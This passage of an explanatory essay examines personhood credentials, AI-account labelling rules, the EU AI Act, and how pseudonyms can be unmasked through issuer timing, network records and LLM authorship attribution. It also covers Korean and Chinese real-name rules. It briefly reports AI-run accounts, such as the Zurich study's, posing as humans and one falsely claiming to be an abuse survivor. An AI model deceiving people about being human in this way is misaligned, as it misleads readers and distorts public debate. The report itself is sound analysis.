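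Instagram has gone further in pressing owners to disclose AI-generated profiles. In August 2026, it renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile". Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles* that the change is meant to show users when they are dealing with an AI-generated character. According to Net Influencer, a profile that adds the label keeps its normal reach. If Instagram finds an unlabelled profile built around an AI-generated person, it notifies the owner and may stop recommending the profile in Reels and Explore.

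That is a sensible incentive, since owners lose nothing by declaring and risk their audience by hiding. But the label describes the person in the pictures, not the operator. An account for an invented model would need the label even if an employee typed every caption, while an account run by an AI agent wouldn't need it if the photographs showed a real woman. harbour_light wouldn't need it either, because it posts only text about local politics.

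Facebook now uses a similar label, "AI-generated Page". *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Meta also announced that users of both platforms must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Unlabelled posts will reach fewer people, and accounts that repeatedly break the rule will lose some recommendations. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, because it has often failed to remove much worse AI videos. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X is testing software that tags posts it classifies as possibly AI-made. This software could tag a person's translated post and miss an agent that writes plainly.

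### What the law requires

The EU's main rule is Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A law amending the Act came into force a few days earlier and postponed some other deadlines, but COBALT, a law firm, notes that it left this date alone. Article 50 has separate duties for providers, who make AI systems available under their own name, and deployers, who use them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the three duties most relevant to social media:

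- Providers must design a system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless that is obvious. The duty covers two-way exchanges in which the AI itself communicates with the person.
- Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

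Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Suppose Marta lets an agent argue about a new bypass from her own account. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so she has no duty to label anything. The agent's provider does have to build in some notice that it is an AI, because the agent is talking to people directly. But if Marta copies its replies and posts them herself, readers aren't interacting directly with the AI, so the duty to give notice probably doesn't apply.

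A campaign office that uses an agent for the same purpose is a deployer. It would have to label posts that inform the public about politics, unless someone with relevant knowledge reviewed their content and the office took legal responsibility for them. A spelling check doesn't count as review, and approving a post in three seconds presumably wouldn't either. A well-staffed campaign could still use this exemption to publish AI-written posts without a label.

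Article 50 doesn't require platforms to label accounts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a platform which only distributes other people's AI content isn't a deployer. The guidelines, which aren't binding, encourage platforms to preserve the marks others added.

US state laws are narrower. California's SB 1001, in force since 1 July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An owner who clearly discloses the bot does not violate it. The law covers only accounts where virtually all posts are automated, and only platforms with at least ten million monthly US visitors. It puts no duty on the platforms. It probably doesn't cover an undisclosed bot that argues about religion,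 or about politics unrelated to an election. Utah's law, in force since May 2024, requires a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the customer clearly asks.

### What a missing label shows

If some accounts carry a "verified human" mark, readers may conclude that an account without one is probably AI. Whether they are right depends mainly on how many people have the mark.

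Take an illustrative platform with 10 million accounts, of which AI runs 5%, or 500,000. Suppose 2% of the AI-run accounts have obtained the mark anyway, which leaves 490,000 without it. If 40% of the 9.5 million people have the mark, 5.7 million people don't. The probability that an unmarked account is AI-run is therefore

490,000 / (490,000 + 5,700,000) = 7.9%.

If 95% of people have the mark, only 475,000 don't, and the probability is

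490,000 / (490,000 + 475,000) = 50.8%.

In general, let a be the share of accounts that AI runs, m the share of those with the mark, and v the share of people with it. Then

P(AI, given no mark) = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)(1 − v)].

An m of 2% is optimistic if owners can rent credentials or ask a friend to pass a check. The last column of the table shows the result if 60% of AI-run accounts get the mark.

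| People with the mark | People without it | Unmarked account is AI-run (m = 2%) | Unmarked account is AI-run (m = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5,700,000 | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 1,900,000 | 21% | 10% |
| 95% | 475,000 | 51% | 30% |
| 99% | 95,000 | 84% | 68% |

When 40% of people have the mark, its absence barely raises the chance that an account is AI-run above the initial 5%. The mark exposes AI-run accounts only once nearly everyone has it, which is also when refusing it harms people most. At 95%, a platform that hid all unmarked accounts would silence 475,000 people to hide 490,000 AI-run accounts. At 99%, readers would be right to distrust an unmarked account, and the remaining 95,000 people would have little chance of convincing anyone that they were human. They would include people who couldn't enrol and those with the most to fear from enrolling.

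A missing bot label is even weaker evidence. If half of the AI-run accounts declared themselves, the chance that an unlabelled account was AI-run would fall from 5% to 2.6%. Readers would have slightly more reason to trust unlabelled accounts, but the remaining AI-run accounts would be those whose owners had chosen to hide. A bot label is therefore useful information about the account that carries it, but a platform shouldn't encourage readers to draw conclusions about unlabelled accounts.

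### Is humanity the right thing to check?

In April 2026, Cloudflare argued that websites should judge visitors by their conduct rather than try to separate bots from people, and should use anonymous credentials to limit those who behave badly. "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", it said. Website operators need to know whether a visitor is attacking the site, overloading it or cheating its advertisers. Someone who has an AI assistant book concert tickets does the site no more harm than someone who books them by hand.

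Cloudflare also sees a limit to what any such system can achieve. It can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once:

- If it is decentralised and anonymous, a blocked visitor can come back under a new name. This is how the web works by default.
- If it is decentralised and accountable, visitors have to identify themselves, for example by logging in through another company, which then learns what they visit.
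- If it is anonymous and accountable, somebody has to make rules and enforce them. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that achieves both for the same party.

Douceur's result supports the first of these points, but the other two are unproven observations about existing systems. Cloudflare hopes for a system that is private, open and accountable, but admits it doesn't fully know how to build one. It considers decentralisation essential on the open web, where anyone should be able to use a device and browser they made themselves.

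Giving up decentralisation and relying on a few issuers would be a smaller change for a social platform than for the whole web, because a platform already decides who may have an account. Personhood credentials take this approach.

Cloudflare's argument about conduct is convincing for the website traffic it discusses but applies poorly to public debate. An AI-run account can be polite, post at a normal pace and break no rule except the one against pretending to be a person. The Zurich accounts mostly behaved like this. When one of them wrote as a survivor of abuse, the harm was the false claim itself, which no measure of traffic would have detected. The European Commission similarly says Article 50 is meant to reduce manipulation at scale and protect democratic processes and trust.

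A proof or a cited statistic is equally good whoever posts it, but people also use a discussion to find out what others think. If forty accounts oppose a bypass, a councillor who reads the thread will take that as a sign of how residents feel, and will be misled if a single agent wrote all forty comments. People also take the time to reply on the assumption that they might change somebody's mind.

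For voting, the most important protection is a limit of one vote per person, because one party with forty accounts distorts a forum poll on the bypass even if a person clicks every button. If Alice's agent votes against the bypass on her instructions, the poll still counts her opinion correctly. But if she lets the agent decide, the poll counts a vote that expresses nobody's view, and neither her credential nor the agent's conduct would reveal this.

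## Who could link a pseudonym back to a person?

Alice posts on a forum as greywren and uses another pseudonym in a patient support group. Someone who wanted to expose her could try to link the two accounts to each other, or to link either one to her legal name. Linking the accounts often leads to her name, because she may have mentioned her employer or home town on only one of them.

Porcelli analyzes the Clear Human Web, his design for blind tokens backed by a state identity wallet, against seven adversaries. The design is a useful test case because its tokens carry no information about the person, so anything that still identifies a user would probably do so in most other designs too.

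### What platforms can learn from their own records

When Alice's browser spends a token, the forum receives a random number, a signature and the identifier of the issuer's key. That identifier is the same for everyone who got tokens from the same issuer in the same epoch, so the forum and the support group couldn't pick out her tokens by pooling the ones they received.

The two sites could still compare other records, such as her network address, which both can see. If she gave both the same phone number or paid both with the same card, they can match the accounts without looking at the tokens, and the phone company or the bank probably knows her name. Hashing the phone numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the same number always gives the same hash. Cloudflare also lists cookies, account state and timing as clues that remain when credentials are unlinkable. A platform that adopts a personhood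 scheme but keeps asking for phone numbers therefore gives up much of the privacy it could have offered.

The combination of issuers a person uses can also help identify them. The IETF warns in its description of the Privacy Pass architecture that a site could ask each visitor for a token from every issuer it accepts. With ten issuers, a visitor might hold any of 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of tokens. On a forum with 10,000 members, the average combination would fit about ten people, and an unusual combination might fit a single person. The IETF recommends that browsers limit how many issuers they use with a site.

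Even a single token can help identify its holder if few people have one like it. If each EU country had its own issuer, a token would show which country it came from. The forum would learn little from a German token, but greywren might be the only member with one from Malta.

### How a refill can expose its owner

An issuer in the Clear Human Web knows a user by a pseudonym and sees when she collects tokens, but it can't recognise the tokens later, even if a forum where she used them hands them over.

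A dishonest issuer could get around this by signing each person's tokens with a different key, so that the key identifies the person. Alice's browser prevents that by accepting only the key on a public list. It is harder to prevent someone from using timing to link a pseudonym to a person.

Suppose 10,000 people each collect tokens from one issuer during a week-long epoch. A week has 10,080 minutes, so if their requests are evenly spread, the issuer receives about one a minute. A forum asks Alice for a token at 14:00. Her browser requests a fresh one, she finds her phone and approves the request in her wallet, and the forum receives the token at 14:12. Only someone who contacted the issuer between those times could have answered the forum's request, which narrows the candidates to about a dozen people, even though mathematically the token could belong to any of the 10,000. If Alice had already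 been holding her phone and had taken only a minute, she might have been the only candidate.

A second login almost certainly singles Alice out. A week later, greywren logs in just after another refill, and the issuer's log yields another dozen people. Each of the eleven other people on the first list had about a 12 in 10,000 chance of appearing on the second, so the chance that anyone besides Alice is on both lists is roughly 1.3%.

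Collecting tokens in advance is the usual way to keep the issuer from learning when a user visits a site. Porcelli makes this the default, although it has a small drawback. A stored token isn't tied to one site, so a dishonest forum could accept Alice's token and then spend it at another site, which would use up one of her visits there. A token made for one site at the time of her visit avoids this, but the issuer then learns when she visited.

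Stored tokens also hide their holders less well just after the issuer changes its key. Twelve minutes into a new epoch, only about a dozen people have tokens signed with the new key, so a new token used then must belong to one of them. If Alice's browser waited a day before using a new token, she would be one of about 1,400. The issuer would have to keep old tokens valid during that day, or she couldn't visit any site that requires one.

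Recovery creates a similar problem because fewer people do it. If 500 of the 10,000 holders lose a phone each year, only one or two a day ask the issuer for a new credential. If greywren's account moves to a new credential the same evening, the issuer and the forum together would have a very short list of people who might own it. Recovery through an email address or phone number is no safer, because the platform then has to keep the data that could link her accounts.

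### What the state could find out

The state issues the record in Alice's wallet, but it doesn't see her refills or her visits. The issuer has to check that nobody has revoked her record, and asking the state about her each time would reveal her refills. In Porcelli's solution, the issuer downloads the whole list of revoked records and checks it privately.

If the state runs the issuer, or obtains its logs, it can match each refill to a citizen. It then knows who holds tokens and how often they collect them, but not where they spend them. It would also need the forum's cooperation and the kind of timing analysis that narrowed 10,000 people to a dozen to link greywren to a name.

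The state can also revoke Alice's record, which stops her next refill, though her existing tokens work until the epoch ends. Revocation could help identify her. If the state suspected a dozen people of being greywren, it could revoke their records one at a time and see when the account stopped posting. That would be slow and conspicuous, but it would need nothing from the forum.

A court would probably start with the simpler step of ordering the forum to hand over the network addresses greywren had used, then asking the internet provider which customer had them. The credential doesn't protect against this. If greywren always used a public library's connection, the court could turn to the issuer instead, but the issuer can only hand over records it has. Porcelli's issuer doesn't need to record refill times. If it kept no record of them, nobody could reconstruct the dozen names afterwards,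 although a court might order it to start recording refill times.

### Network observers and thieves

Alice's internet provider can see which sites she connects to, when, and how much data she sends, even though it can't read her encrypted traffic. It can tell that she uses a token issuer and visits the forum. Greywren's posts are public and timestamped, so the provider could, without the forum's help, compare their times with its customers' connections and find the customer whose activity always matches.

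Porcelli accepts that his design, like the ordinary web, fails against such an observer. He recommends Tor, which works with his tokens and hides Alice's address from the forum and the forum's address from her provider. The provider would still see that she uses Tor, and many sites treat Tor users with suspicion.

A thief who copies blind tokens from Alice's phone can spend them, but learns nothing about where she spent earlier ones, provided that her browser has deleted them. A thief who steals the secret behind a nullifier can learn far more. He can find out where she is a member by trying to open an account on one site after another and seeing which sites refuse because she already has one. If a site also lets people reset a password by producing the right nullifier, he can take over her account and read her messages.

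That thief may well be someone who lives with her and knows her passcode. She can also reveal the connection without any theft, by letting one AI agent manage both accounts. The company that runs the agent may then have both names in a single log, even though her credential was designed to keep them separate.

### Five designs compared

The table covers what each design itself reveals. Network addresses, phone numbers and payment records can expose the users of all five.

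| Design | Who holds the name or biometric | Who can link a person's accounts | Could a court order reveal the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse identity token (Yang and colleagues) | The identity provider holds the legal name; the iris template is public | Anyone who sees the token | Yes, the provider can look up the name |
| Device token (Apple's Private Access Tokens) | Apple knows the device and usually its owner | Apple and the issuer together, as Mozilla warns | Possibly, if both have kept records that match |
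| Iris-based credential (World ID) | Several operators hold shares of the iris code; the images stay on the holder's phone | Whoever has the holder's secret | Not from the enrolment data, which could at most confirm that a known person had enrolled |
| Wallet-based token (Clear Human Web) | The state holds the name; the issuer sees a record without it | Nobody from the tokens; sites and issuer sometimes from timing | Sometimes, if the issuer kept refill times and the state matches its records |
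| Selfie check (Tinder's Face Check) | The platform holds face data and two still images | The platform, and its parent company's other apps where the law allows | Often, because the platform can hand over a picture |

The metaverse token and the selfie check protect a pseudonym least against a court, since a single organisation can connect the account to a name or a face. The iris-based credential protects it best, even though it starts from the most sensitive data, because enrolment doesn't create a record of which accounts a person opens. A court could still order Alice to unlock her phone, which holds the secret.

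### When the posts identify the writer

Alice's posts could also identify her, because language models have become good at working out who wrote something. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind each summary. It identified the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25. At $1 to $4 per search, investigating every member of a 10,000-member forum would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

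In a larger test, the attacker tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. For each profile, software shortlisted the 100 accounts with the most similar summaries, one model chose the likeliest, and another rated confidence in that choice. When Lermen and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the matches it accepted were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, adapted from one that identified Netflix users by their film ratings, found 0.1%.

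People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, so they are probably easier to find than Alice. A test on Reddit comes closer to her situation. Lermen and colleagues split each user's comments into two profiles with a year's gap between them, did this for 5,000 users, and added 5,000 strangers' profiles as decoys. At the same 99% precision, the system correctly paired about a third of the users. Two halves of one account are still more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart. Matching also depends heavily on how much the two profiles have in common. In a test on film discussions, at 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

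Newer models can identify an author from far less information. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no web access and no list of candidates, in *Frontier models need only one text*. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of Reddit comments posted after its training data ended.

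This works only on people whose other writing the model has seen. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users who hadn't posted there at all. The Reddit comments came from people's usual accounts, and the model matched them to usernames, so the result doesn't show how often a model would find a legal name or recognise a second account on another subject. The peer-review result is more worrying because the reviewers wrote anonymously and the model connected them to real names.

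An investigator can also ignore low-confidence guesses. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or higher.

Alice could ask an AI to disguise her style. When Desai and colleagues tried this, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on Reddit comments fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On a smaller set of private peer reviews, it fell from about 41% to about 15%. But a rewritten post still contains the same opinions and experiences. Deleting her old posts wouldn't help against models that have already learned from them.

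The disguise could also get her account mistaken for an AI-run one. Desai and colleagues found that current models recognise AI-written text much better than the detectors that Adler and colleagues described in 2024. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. The documents averaged about 750 words, so the results may be worse for short comments. In a smaller sample, where a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the text, Fable 5.2 classed the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. A platform that removed AI-written posts to stop AI agents would also remove posts by people who use AI to protect their identity.

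Unlinkable credentials alone therefore no longer offer much protection to someone who writes a lot in public. They still protect people who write little or nothing. A patient who only reads a support group's posts, or a resident who only votes in a forum poll, leaves no text for a language model to analyse.

Unlinkability also makes an accuser less certain. A shared identifier is strong evidence that two accounts have the same holder, whereas a model's attribution may be wrong, or someone may have imitated the victim. Opus 5.5 wrote two imitations of each of 166 Reddit users whom it was very familiar with and had recognised from real comments. For 45% of these users, it then attributed at least one of the imitations to the real person. Alice could use that doubt to defend herself in court, but it won't help her against an employer or a violent former partner who is willing to act on a guess.

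### If someone breaks the cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The companies didn't name the algorithms, and Britain's cybersecurity agency wouldn't either, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The public therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any personhood scheme, but it is possible to work out what a break would expose in each design.

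Blind tokens would protect pseudonyms best if an attacker broke the issuer's cryptography. Those in the Clear Human Web use the signatures described in IRTF's *RFC 9474*, which date back to a 1980s proposal for digital cash. An attacker who worked out the issuer's secret key could forge tokens and open as many accounts as they liked, but still couldn't trace Alice's old tokens, because even unlimited computing power can't undo the blinding. The forged tokens would stop working once the issuer switched to a sound scheme and sites stopped accepting the old keys.

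Nullifiers may be less safe. In the simplest version, Alice's secret is an exponent. If someone found a fast way to recover exponents, the forum could compute the secret from greywren's code and find her account in the support group's records. It could also find her public key on the issuer's list, and if the issuer had recorded whose key it was, that record would reveal her name. A nullifier based on a hash function would resist this attack, but not a break of the hash function.

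How a zero-knowledge proof can fail depends on its design. If a break only lets people prove false statements, attackers can create fake identities but can't unmask real people. If it defeats the secrecy, anyone who kept old proofs may be able to extract the information those proofs concealed.

With Yang and colleagues' metaverse token, an attacker who could calculate private keys could impersonate any avatar. This would reveal little about which avatars belong to the same person, because the token already shows that to everyone. It might expose old conversations, since avatars use the same protocol to agree on an encryption key. Apple relays its devices' token requests but can't see which websites they are for. If Apple had stored those requests and their encryption failed, it could identify the websites without the issuer's help.

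An incomplete set of World's secret shares would still reveal nothing, but all the shares travel to the operators over the internet. An eavesdropper who recorded every encrypted share and could later decrypt them could reconstruct the iris code. Selfie videos sent to a platform could also be recorded in encrypted form and decrypted later.

Recorded traffic is a risk for all five designs. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later. If they recorded Alice's connection to the forum and could one day decrypt it, they would see greywren's login coming from her home IP address. Blind signatures wouldn't help, because the eavesdropper wouldn't need the token.

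Switching to post-quantum encryption protects only traffic sent after the switch. Platforms can also delete old logs to reduce what a later break would expose. But a forum has to keep the nullifier of every current and banned member to enforce its limit of one account per person.

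## What has compulsory verification done to anonymous speech?

South Korea and China have made people identify themselves before posting online. More recent age checks require proof of a single fact, which is closer to what a personhood scheme would need. These measures weren't mainly meant to limit each person to one account, so they show only part of what users would lose under such a scheme.

### South Korea's real-name rule

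From July 2007, users had to prove their identity before posting on South Korea's largest websites. Supporters of the rule blamed anonymity for several incidents around 2005 in which anonymous users had exposed and abused people. The rule covered 35 websites in its first year, according to *2010 Heon Ma 47, 252 (consolidated)*, the 2012 Constitutional Court of Korea decision that struck it down. In 2009, the government extended the rule to every site with at least 100,000 daily users, raising the number to 153.

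Most sites used credit-rating agencies to check each user's name against details such as their resident registration number. Users could still post under a nickname, which hid their identity from other readers but not from the site. The site had to keep the identity data until six months after a post came down, or indefinitely if the post stayed up, and investigators could request it.

Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared a large portal's political forum, which showed nicknames, with a newspaper's, which had always shown real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions in the 60 days before and after the law, and did the same around a matching date in 2006.

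| Share of posts | Before and after the law, 2007 | Same periods, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, swearing | 5.2% → 3.7% | 6.0% → 6.7% |
| Nickname forum, slander | 31.2% → 27.7% | 29.2% → 33.5% |
| Real-name forum, swearing | 4.7% → 4.7% | 6.9% → 5.2% |
| Real-name forum, slander | 18.9% → 17.7% | 21.6% → 17.8% |

(For slander on the nickname forum after the law, Cho and Kim print a total of 22.7%, but their counts for each group of users give 27.7%.)

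Swearing on the nickname forum fell by more than a quarter, so the law probably had some effect, but it is less clear that the law made anyone more polite. Of the 199 users who had sworn in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30% a year earlier, when there was no new law. The improvement may have come partly from a change in who was posting. Cho and Kim credit frequent posters in their abstract, but when they followed individuals, they found the improvement among people who had posted only once.

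The law's effect on how much people wrote is also uncertain. Daily posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, then roughly doubled over six months that included a presidential election. Cho and Kim conclude that the topics of the day mattered more than the law. However, only 31% of the people who posted there in the month before the law posted again in the month after it, compared with 37% a year earlier. On the real-name forum, the share rose from 43% to 54%. The law may have driven away some people who valued their nicknames, though other events could also explain the difference.

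*인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010), a study of another Korean portal, did find that people wrote fewer posts and replies and deleted more of what they had written. Slander and swearing decreased in replies but not in the posts that started discussions. The study covered only ten days on either side of the law, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. The communications regulator's own research found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of the total in 2007 and only 0.9 percentage points less in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

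All these studies may understate the effect of moving from real anonymity to verified names, because most large sites had already asked for registration numbers at sign-up.

### The breach and the court's decision

In July 2011, hackers reportedly stole the personal details of 35 million people, more than half of South Korea's population, from SK Communications, which ran the social network Cyworld and the portal Nate. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the country's real-name law made the breach worse. Sites had collected registration numbers before the law, but it required them to keep identity records that they might otherwise have deleted.

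A year later, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. The challengers were an online newspaper and three people who had been unable to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. The court held that having to identify oneself to the website already restricts anonymous speech, rejecting the regulator's argument that the rule left anonymity intact because names never appeared in public.

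The court accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim but found that the rule went further than necessary. Police could often trace offenders through their network addresses, and victims could have posts removed or sue for damages. An offender who used someone else's name and number could evade the check. Millions of people who had done nothing wrong might decide not to comment because they weren't sure what was illegal. The court also noted that the regulator's research showed no significant fall in defamation.

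A personhood credential would meet the court's main objection, because the website would never receive a name. Other objections would still apply. Under the Korean rule, foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number couldn't post, just as people without the right documents couldn't enrol in a document-based scheme. Users could also switch to foreign sites that didn't follow the rule. YouTube turned off uploads for its Korean country setting in 2009 rather than comply, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). A scheme that one platform or country adopts alone would probably lose some users in the same way.

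In 2022, however, the court voted five to four to uphold an identity check for message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### China's network identity number

China requires real-name registration for telephone, internet and banking services, which lets the authorities identify people who comment online, according to Human Rights Watch's *China cybercrime bill entrenches censorship surveillance* (2026). Until recently, each platform had to check its users' identities itself. Since 15 July 2025, the Ministry of Public Security has offered to do this for them:

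1. The user scans an identity document with a phone, then submits a face scan and a phone number. Nationality For All's *China* (2026) lists these steps.
2. The ministry issues a network number and a certificate that carries it. Under the ministry's regulation, 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), the number consists of letters and digits and contains no readable identity data.
3. The user logs in to a platform with the certificate. The platform learns that the ministry has verified the user, and it may not store the real identity of someone who chooses this method, as Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports.

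This would have made the SK Communications breach much less damaging, because the attackers would have stolen codes instead of names. But it doesn't protect users from the state, which can look up the name behind any code. The ministry's slogan for the system translates roughly as "real name, but not displayed".

*《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (管, 2026) reproduces figures that the ministry's cybersecurity bureau published after the first year. By July 2026, 40 million people had obtained a digital identity, up from about six million in May 2025. That is still only about 3% of the population. More than 530 apps and websites accepted it, including WeChat, Weibo and Douyin. The system had carried out 280 million authentications in all, an average of seven per holder, so most holders evidently don't use it every day.

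Enrolment in the service is officially voluntary, but *New geopolitics online identities*, from the German foreign policy institute DGAP, reports that some officials want to make it compulsory. Already, 25 laws, regulations and policy documents mention the service, and some instruct organisations to prefer it.

WeChat and several other apps also use the system in account security checks, partly to find people using accounts registered to someone else, according to the ministry. Human Rights Watch reports that a draft cybercrime law would require platforms to re-verify a user's identity when an account shows "abnormal operations". X and Reddit also challenge suspicious accounts, but users can pass Reddit's passkey check without revealing their legal identity to anyone.

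There seems to be no study of how the number has changed what people write, and censorship would make such a study hard to interpret. When the government invited comments on the draft in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the system to installing a surveillance device on everyone's online activity. Weibo removed her post and suspended her account for three months, according to IBTimes UK's *'Surveillance on Steroids'*. ARTICLE 19's *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Analysis* (2025) reports that more than 80 apps began testing the system within days of the draft's release, long before the rules were final.

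A critic quoted by Chinese Human Rights Defenders worries most about revocation. Someone banned from one platform could previously move to another, but if many platforms depend on one certificate, the authorities can shut a person out of all of them by cancelling it. A sole issuer whose approval everyone needed would have this power even if the credential were perfectly unlinkable and the state couldn't read the names.

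New rules extend the system from 1 March 2027. They create an identifier on a government-controlled blockchain and encourage linking it to tax, transport, digital currency and platform logins. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) warns that this could make it much easier to connect a person's finances, movements and posts, particularly because the identifiers are meant to be permanent.

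### What age checks have shown so far

An age check only has to establish that a user is old enough, which in principle requires no name or lasting identifier. Britain has required age checks on pornography sites since July 2025, and Australia has required large social platforms to keep out under-16s since December 2025. About half of US states have some kind of age verification law.

Many checks have collected far more than an age. In October 2025, Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that attackers had broken into a customer service contractor's systems and may have obtained photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. Porcelli cites research on US states with age verification laws, where one provider serves over 60% of the sites that check. That provider often asks for a photo of the user's face, an identity document and the site the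 user wants to visit.

The European Commission has a more private design. A provider checks the user's age once and gives their app a batch of attestations that prove only that the user is over a certain age. The app shows a site a new attestation each time, so sites can't recognise the user by it. But the provider has seen every attestation it issued, and could identify the user if a site sent one back. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this, and is the preferred method in the specification.

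The version most people can use doesn't have this protection yet. *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the proofs work only in a demonstration build. A security researcher also wrote a browser extension that got the system to accept the same over-18 token repeatedly. This is hard to fix because a site that can't link two visits can't easily tell whether a hundred teenagers are using one adult's proof. A nullifier would let the site count those uses, but it would also turn the age check into a limit on accounts.

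It is uncertain how many people avoid the checks. VPN companies reported a jump in British sign-ups when the checks began, but a sign-up doesn't show what someone used the VPN for. Barnett links to press reports of two Australian studies from 2026. One found no substantial effect from the ban, and the other found that it was failing at the age check itself. Both studies concern whether teenagers stay off social media. The number of adults who stopped using a site because they didn't want to identify themselves would be a better guide to the effect on anonymous speech, but neither study shows it.

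### Do zero-knowledge proofs settle the privacy problem?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued in July 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs don't solve the problems with compulsory verification. Such a proof can hide a date of birth, but it can't stop a site from asking for more than it needs, asking repeatedly, or recording the visitor's network address. It also doesn't help people who can't get a digital ID. And if proving something about yourself becomes easy and seems harmless, sites may demand it in many places where nobody asks today.

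An issuer can track the use of a credential if it takes part in each login or if sites send back attestations that it recognises. A well-designed zero-knowledge proof avoids both, so Barnett, who also writes for the EFF, goes too far in saying that the issuer could track every use. Barnett also warns that a government could press an issuer to cut someone off, as critics of the Chinese system fear.

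SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity systems, replies that the technology matters because promises not to track people aren't enough. If users can prove a single fact without leaving a trail, hackers and governments have no log to seize. Researchers at the browser company Brave also work on these proofs but accept much of the EFF's case. In *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, they concede that proofs alone can't resolve exclusion, revocation or the power of central authorities.

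The two sides mostly disagree about what to compare the proofs with. The proofs are clearly better than sending Discord a picture of a passport. The EFF, however, compares them with a web where most sites require no proof, and by that standard even a perfect proof is a new barrier. This comparison is fair for social platforms if people can currently join them with just an email address.

### Losing the second account

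Unlike the Korean rule or an age check, a personhood scheme that allows one account per person on each platform would stop people from opening a second account under another name, even if nobody ever learned who they were.

People often use second accounts for subjects they can't discuss under their usual name. Reddit users call an account made for one post or conversation a throwaway. *This is a Throwaway Account* (Leavitt, 2015) found that women were much more likely than men to use them. *Understanding Social Media Disclosures of Sexual Abuse Through the Lenses of Support Seeking and Anonymity* (Andalibi et al., 2016) found that people posting about sexual abuse on Reddit were more likely to be asking for support if they used throwaways. Someone questioning their sexuality, or an employee who wants to report a safety problem, has similar reasons not to use an account that friends or colleagues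 know.

When a new account with no history tells a painful personal story, it can be hard for a platform to tell whether it is a survivor's throwaway or one of the University of Zurich's invented AI characters. Limiting everyone to one account would force the survivor to choose between saying nothing and telling her story to everyone who knows her username.

A strict limit of one account per person also makes it harder to resist pressure. MyToken's *Zero-Knowledge Digital ID Faces Major Risks Despite Privacy Gains* summarises an argument by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, that giving each person one ID reduces pseudonymity and exposes people to coercion. Suppose Alice's employer demands to see her forum account. Today she could show him a harmless account and not mention greywren. Under the limit, greywren is the only account she has. If she denies having one, he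 can ask her to open an account while he watches, and the forum's refusal will show that she already has one.

A platform could relax the limit in several ways, but each would also help someone running AI accounts. The table shows what such an operator could do with the credentials of 100 recruited people, assuming the platform accepts only one issuer.

| Rule | What an honest user regains | What the operator gets |
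|---|---|---|
| One account | Nothing | 100 accounts |
| Three accounts | Two other names for any subject | 300 accounts, which can all join one discussion |
| One account per community | A separate name in each community | 100 accounts in every community, with no visible connection between communities |
| One account and one throwaway a month | A fresh name for an occasional sensitive question | 200 accounts at a time, and 1,200 different throwaways a year |

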